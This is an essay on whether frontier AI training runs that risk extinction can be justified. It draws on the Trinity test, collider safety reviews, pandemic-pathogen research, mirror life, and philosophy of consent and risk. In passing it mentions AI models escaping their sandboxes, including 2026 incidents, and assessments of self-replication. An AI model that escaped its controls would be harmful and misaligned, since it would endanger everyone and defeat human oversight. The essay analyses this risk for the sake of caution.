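If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept a risk equivalent to nearly 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones, and kept worrying for years. Bethe was speaking almost half a century later and misremembered the date of Buck's interview, so he may also be wrong about this. If he was right, the test went ahead while one of the project's leaders still feared a disaster that its theorists had ruled out.

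The project was secret, so nobody asked the public. Only a calculation by the project's own staff showing too great a risk could have stopped Trinity on these grounds. The physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, raised the matter again in March 1946, before an underwater bomb test. He admitted that he was not a nuclear physicist, but he thought the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if people later learned how weak the argument had been.

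### The colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A letter to *Scientific American* raised the fear that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he brought up strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more of the same. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, his reply seems to have set off the controversy.

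Brookhaven's director then picked four physicists to examine the danger, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek considered black holes, strangelets and a collision that might tip empty space into a lower energy state and destroy everything. They concluded that established physical laws firmly excluded all three and saw no reason to delay.

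They also made an argument that relies less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that collide with matter at energies like those at RHIC. They have struck the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions produced strangelets that consume matter, one should have destroyed the Moon long ago. The Moon still exists, so the chance that any one collision does this must be tiny. Multiplying the largest chance consistent with the Moon's survival by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper limit on the danger.

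The Moon's survival is imperfect evidence that colliders are safe, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would enter the Moon at high speed and might break up before it could do any damage, whereas two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave one almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, therefore considers cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would end up in stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to be common. On this basis, the paper puts the chance that ten years of running RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth below 2 in 100 million, and calls the experiment safe beyond reasonable doubt.

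Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the true risk from RHIC might well be zero, but he objected that people were treating these upper limits as reassuring in themselves. He argued that to decide whether a limit is low enough, we should ask whether we would still go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation, and Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

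Kent was right about this, at least for the original claims. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per ten years, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time would be 63 percent. The Brookhaven panel had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed such phrases, tightened the limits tenfold and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The most cautious limit in the revised version still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent (2000) reports in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the panel also conceded that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate all the limits drawn from observation.

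Kent did not challenge the panel's theoretical argument, which most physicists found convincing. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version of the panel's report, and as far as he knew nobody had sought approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version. RHIC had no set limit on acceptable risk, not even an apocryphal one like Compton's. The director chose the reviewers, who found no problem, and newspapers reported their reassurance to the public.

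Kent illustrated a possible limit by starting from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect cap the yearly risk of killing about five people at one in a million. Scaled up to the world's population, the cap would be roughly 1 in 10^15 a year, and counting future generations would make it ten million times stricter. He recognised that an experiment's benefits might justify a higher risk, but said that nobody had made that case for RHIC. He wanted scientists to agree on limits before any particular experiment was under consideration, and to involve experts who had nothing to gain from it.

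CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same fears over its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that by then advances in string theory had weakened Wilczek's grounds for saying that accelerators of the time could not make black holes. CERN's reviewers therefore asked what would happen if the LHC did make one. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concludes that known theory rules out stable black holes of the dangerous kind. If the theory were mistaken, either the survival of astronomical bodies would rule them out or they would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. This is a better argument than the one for RHIC, because a mistake in the theory alone would not overturn the conclusion. The reviewers also had years of RHIC data, which strengthened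 the case against strangelets.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop American participation in the LHC. The judge dismissed the case because the US government's share in the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights had already refused an emergency request to halt the start-up. The American courts never had to decide whether the physics was sound. People who might die in a collider accident therefore had no court where they could make the laboratory prove the machine was safe, though on the evidence the laboratory would have won.

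### More dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two research teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations would change that, so that health authorities could watch for them in birds. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold the details. The scientists voluntarily stopped such work in January 2012. Before they resumed a year later, the board changed its mind and both papers were published.

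The formal argument about risk came after the experiments. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that the ferret experiments failed the Nuremberg Code's requirements of necessity and proportion, because researchers could study single viral proteins or compare the genes of existing strains without making a virus that could start a pandemic.

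Lipsitch and Galvani supported this with accident records. American laboratories at the second-highest safety level had reported about 0.2 staff infections per 100 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.998^100) of at least one infection. They cited an estimate that at least one in ten such infections with a transmissible influenza virus would spread widely. Together, these figures imply a nearly 2 percent chance that the programme would start a pandemic.

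Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than the average behind those figures because it had additional barriers, vaccinated staff and plans for isolating anyone exposed. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He was right that the general record might not apply to his laboratory. But a number like that comes from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, which works only if they fail independently, and one careless employee can defeat several at once. Competent people's estimates differed by a factor of millions even for a hazard as well studied as influenza, so the apparent precision of his figure is little reason to trust it more.

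The US government did act, although it seems to have been responding more to accidents than to ethical concerns. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and influenza samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials commissioned an outside assessment of risks and benefits and held public meetings, a fuller review than Trinity or RHIC received. They lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a departmental review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible, until a stricter policy was ready. Officials missed his 120-day deadline for writing that policy.

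The government's control over funding let it influence laboratories within weeks. It had no such influence over laboratories that funded themselves, and the 2025 order called only for a strategy to deal with those.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A complete bacterium made of mirror-image molecules might be dangerous for the same reason. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape and could fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria could not easily attack it. It might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

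In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror cells, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of the scientists had earlier hoped to build such cells themselves. The group asked funders not to support the work and published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why. They did not want to stop research on the molecules alone, which has most of the potential medical benefits. In 2025, researchers and policy specialists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be restricted.

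The people who identified this risk were again those doing the research, but they consulted others before anyone could run the experiment, which they thought was at least a decade away. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead. Their call has no legal force and has not yet been seriously tested, since no laboratory is close enough to running the experiment to lose much by agreeing to it.

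### What is different about AI training

The danger of a frontier training run is harder to calculate than the danger in any of these cases. Cosmic rays had already caused collisions similar to the collider's countless times, and Bethe could compare the bomb with the stars. There is no such comparison for a superintelligence, because nothing in nature has ever produced one. No earlier model has caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about a run that goes well beyond them.

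There is also no theory that predicts whether a training run will produce a misaligned system, as there was for Konopinski and his colleagues, who could calculate the energy gained and lost at each temperature. Häggström compares LA-602's call for further work with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own and also asked for more research. The wording is similar, but LA-602 had already assumed the worst wherever there was uncertainty and still found that the reaction would die out. Under the same policy, a developer who is unsure whether a model will be able to escape, and whether it will want to, would have to assume both, and those assumptions would not support starting the run.

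A sceptic can fairly object that the physicists could refute Teller because he had named a particular reaction, whereas fears about AI are often too vague to refute. But that objection doesn't help a developer who needs to show that a run is safe.

Brookhaven's director could have postponed RHIC for a year without worrying that a rival would run the same collisions in the meantime. AI developers do have that worry, so Trinity is the closer precedent in this respect. Zhao brought up Trinity because he expects competition with China to push people into taking excessive risks. Compton and Oppenheimer continued in 1942 because they feared a German bomb. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason for haste, but the test still took place in July. By then the theorists had dealt with the nitrogen problem, so nobody took that risk needlessly.

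The expected benefits also differ. RHIC offered knowledge about the early universe, so Kent could assume that nobody would accept 120 deaths in exchange. Mirror bacteria offer little that mirror molecules cannot. Frontier AI developers expect their models to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and societies do accept deaths they know will happen for benefits on that scale, as they do with cars. Kent's test therefore doesn't settle the question for AI as easily as it did for the collider. A developer who relies on those benefits would still have to argue that they are worth a stated chance of killing everyone, an argument nobody made for RHIC.

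## Can people consent to a risk that falls on everyone?

Suppose a developer did make that argument, and convinced an impartial judge that the benefits were worth the risk. The people who might die would still not have agreed to it. Many critics consider this the most obvious objection to a dangerous training run. They argue that it is wrong to expose someone to a serious risk of death without her consent. Since a dangerous run would expose everyone, and nobody has asked everyone for consent, they conclude that the run is wrong, whatever good it might do.

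Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The offer is reckless, but he does ask his three passengers first. Häggström remarks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives his company's models might endanger.

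Anyone who thinks a dangerous run could be permissible has to reject one of the steps in the argument, and the first is the easiest to doubt. As stated, it might imply that driving is impermissible. Its supporters can limit it to risks well above those of ordinary traffic, but even then it becomes harder to defend as the number of people at risk grows.

### One refusal is enough

In medicine, consent works as a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a single patient with no medical training can block a treatment even if many expert physicians want to go ahead. We can accept this because her refusal only determines what happens to her, and other patients can still have the treatment.

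A veto is much more powerful when the risk is shared. If each of the taxi's three passengers has a 99 percent chance of saying yes, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^3, or about 97 percent. With 69 people it is about 50 percent, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. For there to be an even chance that all 8 billion people agree, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below about one in 11 billion. Real people influence one another, so the true odds would differ, but one refusal would still be enough for a veto.

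Häggström borrows a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about extending informed consent to large engineering projects. If every affected person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that made the world rich would stop. If they don't, Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent is poorly suited to decisions on this scale.

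An opponent of frontier training could accept the veto for AI and deny that it would stop progress. Railways and vaccines never threatened to kill everyone, so a rule requiring unanimous consent only for projects that might do so would have allowed them. This reply is fair, but we already know that 8 billion people will not all agree. The rule therefore amounts to a ban on such projects, and its supporters would need to defend it as one.

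A universal veto would also forbid some risks that we ought to take. Imagine that an asteroid will probably kill everyone, and that an attempt to deflect it has a small chance of making the impact certain. One person who preferred to trust to luck could block the attempt, or demand a fortune for agreeing to it. The veto is a bad rule even for risks that fall on all of humanity. An AI developer may say that a training run is like the asteroid mission, but that depends on whether humanity needs the run as badly, which is a question about benefits rather than consent.

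Some philosophers have tried to keep consent as a requirement without giving each person a veto. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, mentions Jukka Varelius among those who have written about group consent, though Wong thinks its moral justification remains controversial. One version gives each person power over a decision in proportion to her stake in it. If a city wants to build a reservoir, a farmer whose house would be flooded gets more say than a walker who would lose a pleasant view.

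This seems sensible for reservoirs, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because everyone's life is at stake. If a threat to one's life is enough for a veto, the dilemma returns. If it isn't, everyone gets roughly the same say, and the scheme becomes a worldwide vote. Someone with a fatal disease who hopes AI will find a cure also has her life at stake, and she might vote to take the risk.

### Nobody can opt out

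The closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. The version that worries ethicists most is spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A small test from one aircraft wouldn't change the climate. But to distinguish the particles' effect from ordinary climate variation, researchers would have to release a great many of them over a long period. That could shift rainfall and harm the water supplies and crops of millions of people.

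In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer compare a solar radiation management experiment with a trial of an antidepressant. One person can join the drug trial while another declines, but nobody can take part in the climate experiment unless everyone does. The same is true of a training run that could end in extinction, although its developers, unlike the climate researchers, hope that the run will affect nothing outside the lab.

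A volunteer who changes her mind during a drug trial can also leave, and the trial continues without her. Someone who wants to withdraw from the risk of a training run can't do this, because the developer could end her exposure only by stopping the run. A right to withdraw would therefore let any one person veto the run at any point until it ended. If the danger came from a model that had already escaped, even stopping the run would not end her exposure.

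Medical researchers can exclude people who are unable to consent, for example by recruiting only adults for a drug trial. But a training run that could cause a global catastrophe puts everyone at risk, including the children under 15 who make up about a quarter of the world's population. Parents make medical decisions for their children, usually because the treatment is meant to help the child. It is much less clear that parents may accept a risk to their child's life so that a company can build a better model, and some would refuse.

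People who have not been born yet can't be asked for consent. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) discusses the objection that future generations have not agreed to genetic changes they would inherit. It argues that the debate is confused and that informed consent provides no reason to restrict such changes. The same reasoning applies to AI training. Future people can consent neither to a training run nor to its cancellation, so their missing consent doesn't count more heavily against one than the other. Their interests may still count. If a factory buries poison that will leak in 200 years, it wrongs the people who drink it because it poisons them, not because it failed to get their consent.

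A risk of extinction makes it simpler to decide whose consent to ask for, because the danger is to everyone alive. When a company plans a chemical plant, by contrast, people can argue for years about who is affected.

### Agreeing to something nobody understands

Consent has to be informed, and most people know little about how AI companies train their models. With better education they could learn more, but not how dangerous a frontier training run is, since the developers don't know either. Wong raises the same problem for geoengineering and asks how a consent procedure could overcome ignorance that scientists share.

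Some people go further and say that nobody can validly consent to building a superintelligence, even in principle. We can't predict what a system far more capable than us would do, so we can't know what we would be agreeing to.

People can validly consent to a risk that nobody has measured. The first volunteers to take a new drug accept such a risk, and we don't usually think their consent is worthless. They need to understand what is unknown and how bad the worst result could be. Most adults could understand that a training run might kill everyone, that experts disagree about how likely this is, and that there is no reliable way to find out. Someone who knew all this would have a good reason to refuse. If she agreed anyway, she might be foolish, but nobody would have deceived her and her consent would be valid.

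The wording of the request is a more serious problem. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argues that informed consent offers only limited justification for an action, partly because people agree to an action under a particular description. A person may say yes to "a training run that could help to cure cancer" and no to "a training run that could kill your children", although both phrases describe the same run. A patient can question her doctor until she is satisfied that she has heard everything relevant, but eight billion people can't question a laboratory in that way. Whoever words the request therefore has a great deal of influence over the answer.

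### Consent without asking

If a developer can't feasibly ask everyone, perhaps it could infer their consent. Wong examines two ways of doing this. The first is implied consent, which treats people's behaviour in similar situations as evidence of what they accept. On this view, if the public tolerates one technology, it has in effect accepted others that are about as dangerous.

This method requires showing that the two technologies are about equally dangerous, which nobody can do for frontier training. Wong adds that values may not carry over from one area of life to another. The popularity of AI models shows that people find them useful, but not that they would accept a risk of extinction to get the next model, just as buying a cheap flight doesn't show that a passenger would accept worse maintenance. Wong also warns that implied consent gives power to experts, who would claim to infer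 the public's agreement from their own measurements of risk without asking anyone.

The second method is hypothetical consent, which asks what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for example if they were fully rational and chose by a fair procedure. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. This is the easiest kind of consent to obtain, but the main objection to it is that nobody actually gives it. Wong points out that if certain values explain why rational people would agree, a developer could appeal directly to those values, and the hypothetical agreement would add nothing.

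The accident victim also differs from humanity in two ways. She can't be asked for her consent, while most people can. And almost any sane person in her position would want the operation, while reasonable people would disagree about the training run. One person may think a world run largely by machines would be a sad end to human history, even if everyone in it were healthy and rich. Another may think it would be wonderful. Wong expects this sort of disagreement over geoengineering, because the decision depends on what people think a good life and a good society are. A developer who says any rational person would accept the run is probably describing people who share his hopes.

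### Consent through governments

Governments often make binding decisions without unanimous agreement. When they change tax rates or protect endangered species, people who voted against them still have to comply. In an earlier paper, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed that climate researchers obtain the consent of the global public, perhaps through national representatives. In their later chapter, they accept that large climate experiments would be practically impossible if every individual had to agree. They therefore replace universal consent with political legitimacy, meaning that the institution making the decision must actually have the right to make it, even if people already believe it does.

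Morrow and colleagues take their standard from the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who proposed it for global institutions in general. Under this standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must avoid serious injustice, keep to its stated purpose and do more good than any feasible alternative. It must also be open enough for outsiders to check its actions, challenge its goals and punish it for failing. Morrow and colleagues add that an institution with power over the climate would need the agreement of at least the larger non-democratic states, because so much of the world's population lives in them.

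Morrow and colleagues consider openness the most important of these requirements. They say that even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to hand the decision to a panel of wise and kind experts, the panel would lack legitimacy if the public had no effective way to monitor it and hold it to account. An AI company's board falls much further short, because no state has asked it to decide on the world's behalf and people outside the company can't remove its members.

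Even an institution that met the whole standard might not have the authority to approve a dangerous training run. Morrow and colleagues claim only that it could approve climate experiments, not full deployment, which would have more serious and longer-lasting consequences and might need stricter conditions. A frontier training run that could lead to extinction is closer to deployment in how serious and lasting its consequences could be, even if the developer calls it an experiment. Morrow and colleagues also hold that even a legitimate government may not systematically violate its citizens' basic rights. A vote to kill a minority would have no moral force, but it is harder to say whether a vote to expose everyone to a small risk of death would have any.

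The Oxford Principles, an influential set of rules for geoengineering, are less demanding. As Wong quotes them, they say that researchers should, wherever possible, notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. The underlying idea is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A say is much less than a veto, so this principle avoids Hansson's dilemma. Developers could partly meet it now by announcing a dangerous run in advance and answering objections before they start. This consultation would be worthwhile, but developers could still go ahead without acting on any of the objections.

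Häggström rejects individual consent as unworkable, but he thinks AI companies need democratically legitimate consent from the population at large. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he says we currently have neither. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects them to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, so someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could still agree that the public should decide.

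Elections don't show clearly whether people consent to the risk, because voters may choose a party for its plans for hospitals rather than its policy on AI. A referendum would be clearer. But either kind of national vote, like a national review board, would exclude most of the people at risk. The United States, for instance, has only about 4 percent of the world's population.

It is hard to see how such a vote could bind people in other countries. A citizen who loses a vote at home has decent reasons to accept the result, since she had the same vote as everyone else and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. A Nigerian or a Peruvian who had no vote in an American referendum has neither reason. If the training run caused extinction, the second reason would also fail for the Americans who had voted no, because there would be no next election. Majority rule is normally a good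 way to avoid the problem of vetoes, but the case for it is weakest when the losers might never get another chance to change the decision. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo, and the case for requiring one here is at least as good.

In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that a government could sometimes override another country's refusal of geoengineering. They say that consent isn't absolute, and that others may override the refusal of those who contributed most to the emissions behind the climate crisis. This argument would do little to help an AI developer. Most countries have done almost nothing to create the risk from frontier AI, so they would keep their full authority to refuse. The countries that host the developers would have the weakest standing to object.

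A more modest substitute is a review board like those in medicine. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) describes a framework under which funders should require independent approval before climate research with significant risks, including risks across borders, can begin. Larger or riskier activities should get more detailed scrutiny. The article suggests that universities could treat this as a precedent for other high-risk technologies. Independent reviewers might well stop a reckless run, and they are much easier to arrange than a world vote, but the people they protect would never have agreed to let them decide.

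### What people have asked for

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). By the end of the year, tens of thousands of people had signed it, including researchers, public figures and ordinary members of the public.

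The second condition demands something like collective consent, but the quoted wording leaves open whether the public means the citizens of one country or the whole world, and how much support would count as strong. A narrow majority in a single referendum probably wouldn't satisfy most signatories, but they might disagree about what would.

There is also some reason to doubt that strong public support should be a condition. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, a frightened public could still keep it from people whose lives it might save. Nobody required strong public support before building the internet. But the internet's inventors weren't proposing to create something more capable than humans at nearly everything, and people care about more than safety. They may reasonably want to decide whether to share the world with such a system even if it would never hurt them.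 It seems right that safety alone isn't enough, but the condition needs a procedure for deciding when the public has agreed.

The signatures show that unanimous agreement is out of reach, because tens of thousands of people have publicly refused to accept the development of superintelligence on present terms. But they aren't good evidence of what most people want, since people who sign petitions are not a random sample. An opinion poll with a representative sample can measure that better, although respondents may have thought about the question for only a few seconds, and the wording can change the result, as it did in the AI Impacts survey of researchers. A large majority against a training run would be good evidence that the developer lacked public support, but a large majority in favour would be weaker evidence of consent, because respondents would have expressed an opinion without authorising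 anyone to act on it.

A ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement led by the United States and China, the first members of its executive council. They expect nearly all other states to join, some reluctantly, and would use economic sanctions where persuasion failed. They admit that their plan would give up some beneficial uses of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Two governments deciding what everyone else may build would struggle to meet the test that Morrow and colleagues set for global institutions.

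Supporters of frontier training can fairly say that people who want a ban haven't obtained everyone's consent either. But governments can lift a ban that turns out to be a mistake, although too late for patients who died waiting for a cure that AI would have found. If a training run causes extinction, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. When neither choice can have everyone's agreement, it is reasonable to ask for stronger authorisation for the one that can't be reversed.

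The United Nations has begun to press for rules on AI, though not for a vote. Volker Türk, its High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 with a speech that covered AI among other subjects (*HRC63*, 2026). He warned that unchecked advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and called for "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety "before it is too late" (Raja, 2026, in *UN*). He complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

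Türk wanted the countries that host AI development, or supply what it needs, to agree on what AI should never be permitted to do. It makes sense to begin with those governments because they are the ones that could stop a training run. Their agreement would take the decision away from a few executives, but most of the people at risk live under other governments and would still have no part in it.

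## When may one party impose a risk of death on others?

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk by others, it would be wrong to drive, even carefully, or to throw a frisbee in a park. But if people had a right only against harm, a man who played Russian roulette on a sleeping friend would do nothing wrong as long as the chamber turned out to be empty.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) treats the roulette player as one of two stock examples in this debate. The other is a drunk driver who speeds past without hitting anyone. Both seem to wrong people they don't hurt.

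A theory of risk has to permit careful driving and forbid playing Russian roulette on a stranger. The difference can't be only the size of the risk, because it would still be wrong to fire a revolver with one bullet in a million chambers at a stranger for fun, even if driving to work endangered him just as much. A training run that might kill everyone resembles driving in that it has a serious purpose, but it resembles roulette in that one party decides to go ahead and everyone else has no say.

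### Weighing deaths against benefits

Under the simplest theory, you choose the act with the highest expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This permits careful driving, whose benefits exceed the harm from accidents, but not Russian roulette, where a one-in-six chance of a death far outweighs a moment of fun. A training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause 8,000 deaths on average. If it would also prevent 9,000 deaths on average, and no safer option did as well, it would be permissible and perhaps even obligatory. On this theory, it makes no difference who bears the risk, who gets the benefits or whether anyone agreed.

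Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come, and describes it as very conservative. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 million lives, 12,500 times the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Two supporters of expected value could agree on every probability and still disagree about the training run, because only one of them counts it as a loss when future people never exist.

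Many philosophers reject the whole method because it lets small benefits to many people outweigh a life. In an example of Curran's, a man lies unconscious on a railway track, and a bystander can save him by braking a driverless train, which would make the passengers late. It seems clear that the bystander must brake however many passengers there are, but the method implies that with enough of them, their total inconvenience would outweigh the man's death. By the same arithmetic, a slightly better search engine could be worth 8,000 expected deaths if billions of people used it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a theory in which we consider each person's objection separately.

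### Rights and compensation

One such theory gives people a right against being put at risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers accept this right, but that attempts to spell it out run into "a series of notorious puzzles". Robert Nozick raised one of them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before taking that chance no longer violates their rights. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and many risks just below it can add up to a near-certain violation.

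Judith Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which can be permissible, from violating it, which can't. In a standard example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and stay alive. She infringes the owner's right and owes him for the window, but she does nothing wrong. David McCarthy defended a general right against risk, which can work the same way. A careful driver infringes the right of every pedestrian she passes, but she has a good enough reason to make this permissible. On this view, showing that a risky act infringes the right doesn't settle whether the act is permissible. A developer could admit that a training run infringes everyone's rights and still claim to have a good enough reason.

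Smith looks for a solution in the nature of risk instead. He distinguishes two ways to think about risk, one based on probability and the other on what is normal. When a careful driver kills someone, we expect to learn that something abnormal happened, such as a burst tyre, but when the roulette player's gun goes off, there is nothing to explain. It is hard to say which of these a disaster in training would resemble. After the incidents of July and September 2026, a model's escape from its sandbox no longer seems very abnormal, but an escape that killed everyone would still need a lot of explaining.

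The hiker's debt for the window suggests another condition, that people who impose risks must be able to compensate their victims. Drivers meet this condition by buying insurance, but a developer could not compensate anyone after extinction because no one would be left to pay or be paid. If imposing a risk is permissible only when the victims can be compensated, a training run that might kill everyone is impermissible unless the developer can compensate people in some other way.

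A developer might try to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose people would accept small risks at a rate of $10 million per expected death. A fair price for a one-in-a-million risk would then be $10 per person, or $80 billion for 8 billion people, which a very rich industry could conceivably raise. At the illustrative risk of one in 950 used earlier, the price would be about $10,500 per person and $84 trillion in total, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Poor people would probably accept less, but only because they need the money more, which is a bad reason to pay them less.

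Developers couldn't pay for much smaller disasters either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a misaligned AI system with a nuclear meltdown and argues that both could cause more harm than any industry could compensate. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage from an accident. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The company would go bankrupt long before paying that sum, and most of the victims' families would get nothing. The prospect of damages would also do little to make the company more careful, because it would pay no more for a million deaths than for the number that would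 bankrupt it.

Nozick also thought that a person forbidden to do something risky could be owed compensation. If the authorities forbid an epileptic to drive because he might hurt other people, they should compensate him, because driving is an ordinary part of life. A developer forbidden to carry out a frontier training run could hardly make the same claim, because very few organisations can afford one and nobody needs one to live normally.

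### Two ways to endangering everyone

Contractualism, developed by T. M. Scanlon, also considers objections one person at a time. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) explains that the natural way to apply this test is to compare the strongest complaint any one person has against the principle with the strongest complaint anyone has against the alternatives. Different people's complaints are not added together, so no number of late passengers can outweigh the man on the track. James Lenman thought contractualism was well suited to explaining why people can reasonably accept a risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly.

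Contractualists disagree about what a person's complaint depends on when nobody knows the outcome. On the ex ante view, it depends on her own prospects before the outcome is known, so someone who faces a one-in-a-million risk of death has a very weak complaint. On the ex post view, it depends on the harm that somebody would suffer in the outcome, usually discounted by its probability, even if nobody can yet say who that will be. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. Counting ex post complaints makes most public policy hard to justify, because nearly every large policy kills someone, but counting only prospects makes it unclear how contractualism differs from adding up harms and benefits.

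Two imaginary training runs illustrate the difference. The first produces a model that gives medical advice to all 8 billion people and has a separate one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake with each of them. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone, and is otherwise harmless.

| | Faulty advice | Possible extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
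| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 999,999 in a million |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the worst-off person dies | practically certain | 1 in a million |

With faulty advice, the number of deaths would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. With possible extinction, it would be either zero or 8 billion.

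Someone who only multiplies deaths by probabilities can't distinguish the two runs, and needs another reason, such as the loss of future generations, to call the second one worse. An ex ante contractualist who looks only at each person's own risk of death can't distinguish them either, because that risk is one in a million in both cases.

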